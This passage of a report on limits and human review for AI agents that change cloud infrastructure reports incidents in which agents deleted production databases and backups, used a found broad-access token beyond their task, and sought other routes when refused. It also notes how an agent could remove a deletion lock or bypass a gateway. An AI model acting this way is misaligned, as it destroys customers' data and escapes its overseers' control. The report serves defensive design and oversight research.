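In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credentials problem, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

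PocketOS lost three months of reservations, along with new customer sign-ups and other data that the rental firms needed every day. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway had backups at another site and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive hearing about the problem. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the case. Chandler also reports that PocketOS had to go back to a three-month-old backup, which left large gaps, though this was probably before Railway recovered the rest.

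The agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule didn't cover cloud storage. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model composes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

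Technical limits would have helped whatever the reason. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account of which ones were missing:

| Limit | At the time of the deletion | Railway's response |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account | Plans to make each token's reach more obvious |
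| Separate test and production access | The same token worked in both | Already offered tokens for a single environment |
| Delayed deletion | 48 hours on Railway's website, but none by the route the agent took | 48 hours by every route |
| Backups out of reach | The deletion also made the customer's backups look unavailable, though off-site copies survived | Delays the deletion of backups too |

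Crane also complained that Railway hadn't asked anyone to confirm the deletion. He wanted a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. A box that asks the user to type "DELETE" wouldn't stop an agent that can type the word itself.

The delay should prevent the immediate, permanent loss of a volume, and Abdelwahab writes that the same thing can't happen again. But an agent with a broad token could still take a database offline until someone restores it. Railway's Guardrails feature also lets administrators block certain actions for a whole team. When Abdelwahab described it, its only two policies restricted public network access, so neither would have stopped the deletion.

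### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had caused it, and Amazon denied this. The newspaper's account below comes from The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, and Amazon's comes from its press statements and a response it published.

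| | *Financial Times*, citing Amazon employees | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A brief, "extremely limited" event affecting one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Cause | Engineers let Amazon's agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which was user error |
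| Part played by AI | The agent had the engineer's permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change | A coincidence, since the same could happen with any tool or by hand |
| Other incidents | A second outage involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The accounts of the December outage disagree more about how to describe it than about what happened. Amazon calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which accepts that they were involved. Amazon is also right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But it kept its review of the outage internal, so outsiders can't establish whether an engineer working without Kiro would have deleted it.

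A firm choosing limits can learn from either account that the role was too broad and that no second person had to agree. Amazon pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this doesn't provide a second check if the agent asks the engineer who gave it the task. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Stack noted that the company hadn't said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

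### The limits and the failures they stop

Each of the following limits stops a different failure, so a firm that lets an agent change live systems needs most of them.

| Limit | Failure it stops |
|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | The agent can do everything that an engineer can |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | An agent with one small task can reach every project |
| Separate accounts for test and production | A mistake about the environment destroys live data |
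| Deletion locks and delays | A single command destroys data for good |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | The same command destroys the copies |
| Quotas on machines and spending | A repeated mistake runs up a large bill overnight |
| Staged rollout | A bad change reaches every server at once |

An agent that logs in with an engineer's credentials has all of that engineer's access, and the provider's log records both the agent's and the engineer's actions under the engineer's name. If the agent has its own identity, the firm can give it less access than the supervising engineer has, and can switch it off in an emergency without locking out the person who has to repair the damage.

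Credentials should cover one project and one environment, and expire when the task is likely to be over. Railway offered narrow tokens before the PocketOS deletion, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work needed. At the invented firm, the default agent setup should therefore produce the narrowest credential, and anyone who wants a broader one should have to ask. The firm should also look for old tokens on laptops and delete them, because an agent with a narrow credential may find one that gives it more access.

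Test and production systems are safest in separate cloud accounts. If they share an account and differ only in their labels, the safety of the production systems depends on the agent reading the labels correctly. With separate accounts, an agent that tries to delete a production volume with a test credential gets an error message.

A deletion lock makes the provider reject requests to delete a resource until someone removes the lock. With a lock on the orders database, AWS would have rejected the deletion that began the replacement, and the orders would have survived. But engineers often set the lock in the same text files. An agent that can edit those files could remove the lock in one change and delete the database in the next, perhaps after an error message showed that the lock had blocked the deletion. For production data, only a person's account should be able to remove locks.

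The length of the delay should depend on how soon someone would notice that the data is missing. Customers would notice a missing live database within minutes. But if an agent deletes an archive at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends at six on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. For data that people open once a quarter, the delay has to be longer than a quarter, or the firm has to rely on its backups.

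Those backups need to be somewhere the agent can't reach. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, while using the agent Claude Code to work on another website. He was moving that site to AWS, he writes as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The AI Incident Database reports that the automatic backups were deleted too, putting two and a half years of data at risk.

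AWS restored the data within a day, after Grigorev had paid for faster support. According to Chandler, Grigorev then added backups in more places, turned on deletion protection and began testing every day that he could restore the data. Without such tests, a firm may not discover that a backup is incomplete until it needs it. Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent to run Terraform, including the command that destroys infrastructure.

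Spending quotas keep a repeated mistake from running up a large bill. Suppose the invented firm's agent tries to start a machine that costs $3 an hour, wrongly concludes that the attempt failed, and tries again every minute. After an eight-hour night, 480 machines are running, which have cost about $5,800 and are adding $1,440 an hour. A quota of 20 machines would keep the night's bill below $480. An alert about the bill is less reliable, because billing figures can arrive hours late and the alert may go unread until morning.

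The firm should check which costs a quota covers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent* that AWS announced spending caps in December 2026 for Bedrock, its service for running AI models. A cap on Bedrock can limit the cost of running the agent's AI model, but the firm would still need a quota on the servers the agent starts.

In a staged rollout, the agent changes a few servers first and continues only if they stay healthy. For example, it might update two of 200 servers, wait half an hour, update 20 more, wait again and then update the rest. A fault that appears within half an hour affects two servers instead of 200. Staging doesn't help with a slow fault, such as a program that fills up its memory over a week, or with a resource that exists only once. The orders database can't be replaced in stages, so it needs the lock and the backup.

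### AWS Greenlight and what a proof covers

Limits like these are mostly simple, such as whether a credential works in an account. Firms also have rules that depend on circumstances, such as "never delete a volume without making a backup first". AWS announced Greenlight, a service for such rules, in December 2026 and offers it as a preview.

Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, explains the appeal. Most businesses have people review an agent's critical decisions, which means that the agent keeps waiting for them. Testing the agent instead can't cover every situation. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, added an argument about repetition, which Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, reports. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, he said, an agent has only about a 35 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without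 one. The calculation is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

so the exact figure is nearer 37 per cent. The invented firm's agent makes 1,000 changes a month, and at that error rate it would get through about one month in three without a mistake. The formula assumes that errors are independent. It also counts a trivial error the same as a disaster, so the result says little about how much damage to expect.

Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how the service works:

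- At the start, the agent can't use any tool or network address. The firm decides which ones to allow.
- A language model drafts rules from the firm's procedures, security standards and records of what agents have done before.
- Greenlight checks the rules for conflicts and for ways to reach something the agent shouldn't have access to.
- The firm sees which past actions a new rule would have blocked, and accepts or rejects the rule.
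- A gateway or a sandbox (a closed environment in which the agent runs) then checks every action and blocks those that break a rule. Since this happens outside the agent, the agent can't change or bypass the rules.

The checking uses automated reasoning, which treats rules as statements in mathematical logic. Suppose the firm's rule is that the agent may delete a volume only after backing it up in the same task. Automated reasoning covers every possible sequence of actions, not just the ones a test would try, and either finds a sequence that breaks the rule or proves that there is none.

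The method can also find permissions that are dangerous only in combination, a use that Millward (2026) mentions in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. For example, an agent might have permission to copy live data into test storage and to open test storage to the internet. Each permission looks harmless to the engineer who grants it, but an agent with both could publish customer data.

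Garman's claim that such a proof leaves no chance of misinterpretation is true only once the rules are in mathematical form. A language model drafts the rules from the firm's documents, and it can misread them, or the documents can be wrong. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that mathematics can prove a rulebook consistent but can't prove it right. If the firm's rules protect production databases but omit the storage that holds the backups, an agent with access to that storage can delete the backups without breaking any rule.

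Dickson, who praises AWS for documenting the limits openly, lists some other gaps:

- The proof assumes that tools report correctly what they have done. If the backup tool reports success after saving an empty file, the agent may delete the volume.
- A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another. A rule about "production" may miss a server labelled "prod".
- The check applies to the gateway that the firm names, and doesn't establish that the agent has no other way in.
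- For some questions the analysis reaches no conclusion.

In the PocketOS case, the agent used a token it had found and contacted the provider, Railway, directly. A gateway rule wouldn't have stopped this, because the request wouldn't have passed through the gateway. A sandbox that blocked unapproved network addresses should have stopped it, unless the agent needed Railway's address for its ordinary work.

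Some rules are also too vague to enforce automatically. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, contrasts a limit on refunds, which a machine can apply, with an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. The invented firm has the same problem with "don't disrupt important customers". It would have to list the customers and the hours when nobody may restart their servers.

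Dickson advises firms to run new rules first in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked. He also recommends keeping a person present for any irreversible action until the rules have proved reliable. That safeguard seems right for deleting live storage, provided the reviewer reads the request.

### Where automatic limits do better than people

Human control of computing resources has drawbacks, and Google measured some of them long before today's agents. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google's engineers had to state how much processor time and memory each program could use. The system could shut down a program that exceeded its memory limit, so engineers asked for much more than they needed, and the excess stood idle.

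Autopilot set these limits automatically, using machine learning and hand-tuned rules to predict a program's needs from its past use. Rzadca and colleagues measured slack, the share of the reserved capacity that a program doesn't use:

slack = (limit − use) ÷ limit

Slack was 46 per cent when people set the limits and 23 per cent with Autopilot. For programs that use 100 gigabytes of memory in total, that means reserving about 130 gigabytes instead of 185. Even with these tighter limits, Autopilot cut the number of programs that suffered severely from running out of memory by a factor of ten. People had evidently been setting some limits too low as well as many too high.

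The comparison is limited because the researchers worked on Google's own system, and the programs that used Autopilot may have differed from those that didn't. It is also six years old and provides no direct evidence about language-model agents. Those agents have also done well at some routine provisioning. In the 2025 tests by Yang and colleagues, two of the four prototypes, both of which wrote code or commands, succeeded in every trial that involved creating virtual machines and connecting them. The prototype that clicked through the provider's website succeeded in only a third of the trials.

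Autopilot had an easier job than an agent with access to a whole cloud account. It could change how many copies of a program ran and how much capacity each copy got, but its job didn't include deleting databases or granting access. It also got quick feedback, because a program that runs out of memory fails visibly. The invented firm's agent has a similar job when it resizes test servers within a quota, which is another reason not to require approval for those changes.

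Google still had to persuade its engineers to use Autopilot. One thing that helped was showing them, before they switched it on, the limits it would have set for their programs. The invented firm could do the same for its live servers, where engineers have more reason to be cautious, by listing the agent's proposed sizes next to the current ones.

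## Making human approval catch errors

Even with limits set in advance, a person should still approve some changes, such as deleting live storage or granting access to customer data. The invented firm has so far assumed that the engineer reviewing these changes catches 70 per cent of the harmful ones. Recent evidence suggests that an engineer who approves changes all day may catch far fewer.

### The dispute over approval

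Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that having a person approve an agent's actions isn't necessarily the best safeguard. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports his comments to The Register, a technology news site. He said people who approve one action after another start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency room nurses. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency.

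Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells AI agents and the computing power they run on, and customers who must approve every action will probably use agents less. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon projected $200 billion of capital spending for 2026 while investing heavily in AI. This commercial interest doesn't make Brandwine wrong, but AWS's own Ops Agent still needs a customer's approval before it changes anything.

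The best argument for approval is that a reviewer may have information the tool lacks. The agent may detect that no program has read a storage volume for a year, while the engineer knows that it holds records the customer's auditors will want in March, a fact that no quota or credential contains. Some losses are also permanent, so by the break-even rule for approval, it is worth paying even a poor reviewer to check deletions of live storage. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review of any AI-assisted change that affects revenue, compliance or customers.

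Brandwine's objection is mainly about repetition. It applies fully to the fortieth request an engineer reviews in a day but hardly at all to the only one, so much depends on how quickly reviewers get worse as they review more requests.

### How often people notice a bad request

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running programs, can have it ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if only 3 per cent were harmful. By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently reading the plans, though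 they may reject them simply because they dislike the approach.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The invented firm's agent proposes 48 changes a day, so an engineer who approved them all would be close to 50 requests by the end of each day.

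An automatic check, in which an AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing permission requests with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no data of their own to lose, so engineers working on a live database would probably be more careful. People who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner, which may partly explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent.

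The automatic check has weaknesses too. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. An engineer who has spoken to the customer is better placed to judge what the customer agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

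People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where 34 participants approved or refused an agent's actions as they came up. Each saw seven actions that overreached, and together they refused 60 per cent of them. Other participants wrote permission rules for the agent beforehand, and these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. Only 16 people in that comparison wrote rules, so the true gap could plausibly be from 10 to 40 points. An engineer's rules for a cloud account might also be better than these participants'.

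The two experiments differ in many ways, but the number of bad requests may explain part of the gap between 14 and 60 per cent. Someone who has already found two bad requests has a reason to look for a third. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad request, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones.

Real IT work is closer to the testers' situation. In *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, reviewed how financial firms manage changes to their systems. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the review found that 1.6 per cent of changes in 2019 caused an incident. A reviewer would therefore see about 60 changes for every one that went wrong, and nobody could have foreseen some of those faults.

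### Requests that people can't judge

People approve errors partly through inattention, but also because many requests don't contain enough information for a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

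Too many requests can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Experienced developers use other shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was running. They put more effort into setting limits, agreeing a plan with the agent and reviewing the result. When they reviewed the result, many relied on one of four shortcuts:

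| Shortcut | How it can fail in provisioning |
|---|---|
| If the plan looks good, the work is good | The agent does something that wasn't in the plan |
| If the tests pass, the change is correct | No test checks whether the backup can be restored |
| Skimming will reveal any serious problem | One word in a long file destroys a database |
| In unfamiliar territory, the agent probably knows best | The reviewer can't recognise a mistake |

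Relying on the plan is safer when the agent works through Terraform, which can hold it to the saved plan.

One developer read and approved every line instead of taking shortcuts, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's understanding of the code. Others complained that they had to start again after every correction, because an agent asked to fix one fault may also change something else. The provisioning agent should therefore mark everything that differs from the version the engineer rejected.

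The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 mostly gave agents small tasks. Skimming becomes riskier as agents run for hours and change more at a time.

### What outside approval achieves

Many organisations send changes to a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that approves or rejects them. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a Google research programme, studied this practice in 2019, before today's agents existed. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes, but it was associated with slower delivery. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

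DORA's explanation is that teams waiting for a board save up their changes and release them in larger batches. A large batch can do more damage, and a fault is harder to find among 50 changes than among two. Board members may also be too far from the work to understand what a change will do.

This evidence is only a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since a company may set up a board because it has many outages. The finding also doesn't mean that all change control is useless. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management was associated with much better availability, but that sending every change to a board made no measurable difference.

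The British regulator also questioned boards. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes the regulator reviewed, and that some had never rejected one. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, because only 3.8 per cent of major changes caused an incident. Even if the boards had approved everything, a perfect board, rejecting only the changes that caused incidents, would still have approved about 96 per cent. A board that never rejects anything is more suspicious, although teams may prepare more carefully if they know someone will question them.

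Emergency changes failed slightly less often than others, at 1.5 per cent. According to Pinsent Masons, the regulator suggested that people are more aware of the risk in an emergency. If so, a reviewer's attention may matter more than the length of the procedure.

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, that automated tests catch what they can, and that high-risk changes get extra scrutiny. AI makes these checks more important. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI helps organisations deliver more software but often makes it less stable. If a review board already delays changes when it handles 100 a month, it would delay them longer if it had to handle 1,000.

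### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to the *Financial Times*. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, says that Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million in another on 5 March.

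News organisations reported two kinds of new review:

- Under a 90-day "code safety reset", two people had to review each change to about 335 critical systems. Engineers also had to document the change and pass automatic checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction".
- Senior engineers had to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

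Amazon denies requiring the senior sign-offs, saying in its published response that it did not introduce new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The two-person rule could still exist, since it reportedly covered critical systems whether or not engineers had used AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial of the senior sign-offs. Wharton presents additional senior reviews as fact, so its account of Amazon's response to the outages needs caution.

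The role of AI is also in dispute. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that AWS wasn't affected. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the damage to systems that let one team's mistake spread too far. According to the *Financial Times*, an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about those incidents.

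Whichever account is right, the engineer who followed the wiki advice was already a human check between an AI tool and a live system, and could have caught the mistake only by knowing where the advice came from and how old the source was. The outage of 5 March had a different cause. According to the internal documents, someone deployed a change without formal approval, so a more careful reviewer wouldn't have helped. The firm in this report's example can prevent this by technically blocking any high-risk change that lacks approval.

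None of these accounts compares failure rates before and after the reset, so they can't show whether two-person review worked.

### How much the firm can review

The hypothetical firm has 1,000 infrastructure changes a month. Reviewing all of them for five minutes each would take 83 hours, while reviewing only the riskiest 30 for 20 minutes each would take 10 hours.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 changes would do harm. Six of these are among the riskiest 30 and would cost $5,000 each, while the other four would cost $250 each. Without review, the firm would lose $31,000 a month. An engineer's time costs $60 an hour.

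| | Time | Harmful changes caught | Losses prevented | Remaining losses plus cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 0 | $0 | $31,000 |
| All 1,000, detection rate 0.7 | 83 hours | 7 | $21,700 | $14,300 |
| All 1,000, detection rate 0.1 | 83 hours | 1 | $3,100 | $32,900 |
| Riskiest 30, detection rate 0.7 | 10 hours | About 4 | $21,000 | $10,600 |

When the detection rate falls from 0.7 to 0.1, nine harmful changes get through instead of three, and the firm loses another $18,600 a month. It would then be better off without review, because it spends $5,000 on engineers' time to prevent $3,100 of losses. Nobody would notice this from the approval log, where the engineer would still appear to be approving changes carefully all month.

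The advantage of reviewing only 30 changes depends on choosing the right ones, but the choice doesn't have to be perfect. If only one of the six expensive changes were among the 30, the review would still prevent $3,500 of losses on average, slightly more than a tired engineer would prevent by reviewing all 1,000.

The detection rate of 0.7 is an assumption, and none of the studies above tested whether 20 minutes is enough to achieve it. The firm can measure its own rate with seeded errors.

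*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple way to choose which actions need human approval. Fixed rules first block the most dangerous actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and only the rest go to a person. At the invented firm, the rules might forbid deleting a production database and allow resizing a test server. The 30 changes left for a person to review might be 5 deletions of live storage, 10 grants of access to customer data and 15 changes to live databases.

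An automatic check can screen the other 970. Anthropic found that its check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. At that rate, the firm would get about four false alarms a month. The rate for infrastructure changes could be quite different, so the firm would have to measure it.

A shorter list may also make the work more bearable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or on the kinds of answers the AI tended to get wrong.

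### What a request should show

When a customer asked for encryption of its orders database, Terraform's plan said "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". That is accurate, but an engineer in a hurry could easily approve it. A better request would show:

- The customer asked for the orders database to be encrypted.
- This change destroys the database and creates an empty one. The customer can't take orders until someone restores the data.
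- On Monday, an engineer approved a change that keeps backups for one day instead of 30. Anyone who finds a problem after tomorrow will have no backup to restore.
- The agent assumes that last night's backup is complete. Nobody has tested it.
- Restoring the backup takes three hours and loses every order since 2 a.m.

The reviewer doesn't need to read code to see that this change should wait. The third item matters because each change might look acceptable on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) covers this problem, where an action permitted alone completes something the user has forbidden. It recommends restating what the user wanted, tying the review to the exact action, showing the combined consequence and making every claim checkable. In the example, the statement about the backup should link to the backup's log.

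Where possible, ordinary software should work out a plan's effects so that the approval request doesn't depend on the agent's description. An agent that wrongly classifies a database as test-only will describe deleting it as harmless. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from its automatic check so that a persuasive explanation can't get a dangerous action approved. A human reviewer can benefit from the agent's reasons, but should see the effects first.

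### Who reviews, and with how much time

The reviewer should be someone other than the person who asked the agent for the change. The requester wants the task finished, so they have a reason to approve the change, and they may share the agent's misunderstanding. The reviewer also needs to know the system well, so a colleague on the same team is usually a better choice than a distant manager.

For the five deletions, the firm could require two reviewers, which would add less than two hours a month. If each independently catches 70 per cent of harmful deletions, together they catch 91 per cent. Two inattentive reviewers who each catch 10 per cent would together catch only 19 per cent. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same well-hidden mistakes, and each may rely on the other to read carefully. The firm can reduce this reliance by having each reviewer write down a decision before seeing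 the other's.

The 30 reviews take ten hours a month, so half an hour a day is enough. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026) recommends setting aside fixed periods for reviewing AI output and alternating AI-heavy work with other tasks. This advice comes mostly from practitioners' experience, but it takes little effort to follow. Urgent repairs can go to the engineer on duty. If nobody responds to a request to delete something, the agent should keep waiting rather than treat silence as approval.

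Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own actions (which fatigue can weaken) and the motivation to do the job properly. An engineer whose manager complains about every delay may formally have the power to intervene but will soon lose the motivation to review properly. At the invented firm, a refusal should stand unless a named senior engineer overturns it in writing. The project manager shouldn't be able to send the same request to one colleague after another until somebody agrees.

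A reviewer who refuses an agent's action should tell the agent why. Brandwine described agents that become fixated on one destructive method, such as deleting and recreating a database they were only supposed to upgrade. If such an agent is told only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. He said that Amazon gets much better results when it explains that the action would disrupt production. Telling the agent that its action would take the customer's shop offline is therefore more useful than just refusing it. The agent should still be denied the credentials it would need to carry out the action.

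### Recording what the reviewer saw

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each approval with the evidence shown to the reviewer, the reviewer's identity, the version of the rules in force and the exact change, because a log entry with only a name and a time doesn't show what the person approved. Like KedgeFlow's gateway, a separate program blocks any change that doesn't match the record, provided the agent has no credentials of its own for making the change.

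The design also lets a workflow reuse an earlier approval, but only if the relevant circumstances and rules are the same and the first reviewer's authority is still valid. At the invented firm, an engineer's approval to delete one old volume therefore wouldn't cover another that only looked similar.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the idea by reconstructing approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. This shows that such records are feasible, but not that reviewers who use them catch more mistakes.

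The invented firm can use the records to find out why an engineer approved a harmful change. If the request left out that the backup was untested, the firm should improve the request. If this was clear in the request and the engineer approved it after eight seconds, the firm should look at how many other requests the engineer had that day.

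## When a manager should overrule the tool

An override helps when the manager has accurate, relevant information that the tool lacks. It usually hurts when it comes from habit, self-interest or distrust. Refusing to let an agent delete a storage volume leaves things as they were, but a manager who rejects a staffing proposal has to put someone else on the job, and the firm gains only if that person is a better choice. Managers can't assume they will choose better, since people working with AI tend to do worse than the better of the two would alone.

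### Two overrides at the invented firm

Suppose the planning tool proposes Ben for a six-week database migration that starts on Monday. Ben told the manager yesterday that he needs an operation in the third week and will be away for a month. He hasn't booked the leave yet, so the tool counts him as free, and the manager overrules it and chooses Carla.

Psychologists call such a fact a "broken-leg" cue, after an example by Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) calls such cues a common and sensible reason to adjust a forecast.

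A month later, the tool proposes Carla for another migration. The manager gives it to Ana, who did the last five, because Ana is the best at databases. But the tool's ranking already included Ana's skills and ratings, so the manager has counted her skill twice. The tool ranked Carla first because Ana had little free time. Choosing Ana also makes the manager's month easier, because she needs no supervision, but it delays her other projects and Carla misses the chance to learn from the migration.

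Choosing Ana could still be right, for example if the customer has threatened to leave unless she does the work and the tool doesn't have that information. A manager who wants to override the tool should be able to name a fact it lacks and explain how that fact changes the answer, rather than just say that Ana is "a safe pair of hands".

### What store managers know

The field evidence on overrides comes from shops and warehouses, not IT projects. The study closest to staffing, by Caleb Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo, examined an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff in grocery stores. According to Harvard Business School, the study used five years of records from more than 500 stores. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) presents the work as showing how managers can make a store's staff more productive by overriding the tool.

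This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from ordinary records rather than a randomised experiment. Managers who override well may also run their stores well in other ways.

In another chapter of Kwon's dissertation, Kwon and Raman argue that irregular schedules can match staff to demand more closely but also make people late or absent more often. A scheduling tool may miss the second effect. A manager who keeps someone's hours steady may therefore be right even if the tool's schedule looks more efficient. Similarly, a developer whom the tool moves between projects every few days may get less done than the plan assumes.

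### New cases and familiar ones

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes a field experiment that Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran with an American car parts retailer. The retailer's tool used local car registrations, weather and sales history to identify parts that weren't worth their shelf space. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices and kept those parts.

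For 12 months, the company ran an experiment on more than 30,000 products. It followed the buyers' overrides in some stores, chosen at random, and ignored them in others. The stores where it followed the overrides were 5.77 per cent less profitable.

For parts that were new to the market, however, the overrides increased profitability by more than 23 per cent. The tool had no sales history for these parts, but the buyers had heard from suppliers which ones were failing. Car dealers handle most repairs while a car is under warranty, so the suppliers who sell to those dealers learn about failures early. The buyers' overrides lost money overall because most of the range consisted of older parts, for which the tool had plenty of data.

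Buyers may not concentrate their overrides where they help most. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports on a study in which the odds of an override were only 10 per cent higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one. At those odds, a buyer who overrode half the recommendations for five-year-old parts would override about 52 per cent of those for new parts.

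By this reasoning, the invented firm's manager should trust the tool most on work with many past examples, such as routine bug fixes by long-serving developers. The case for an override is stronger on the firm's first project in a new programming language, or when a developer joined last month and has no ratings. But novelty alone isn't enough, because a manager who knows nothing about the new language lacks the advantage the buyers had from talking to suppliers.

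### Large and small changes

Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, lets software set most of its prices, but its category managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, 2024) tested these overrides in two experiments by blocking them for randomly chosen groups of products. The category managers didn't know about the first experiment.

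The first experiment covered only overrides that looked likely to do badly. To find them, the researchers used the company's software to predict the difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's, and took the worse half. The second covered the whole range. The results below show what happened to products with an override when Zalando blocked it:

| | Overrides predicted to do badly | All overrides |
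|---|---|---|
| Products in the experiment | About 33,000 | About 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | Up 30% | Up 14% |
| Sales | Down 65% | Down 39% |
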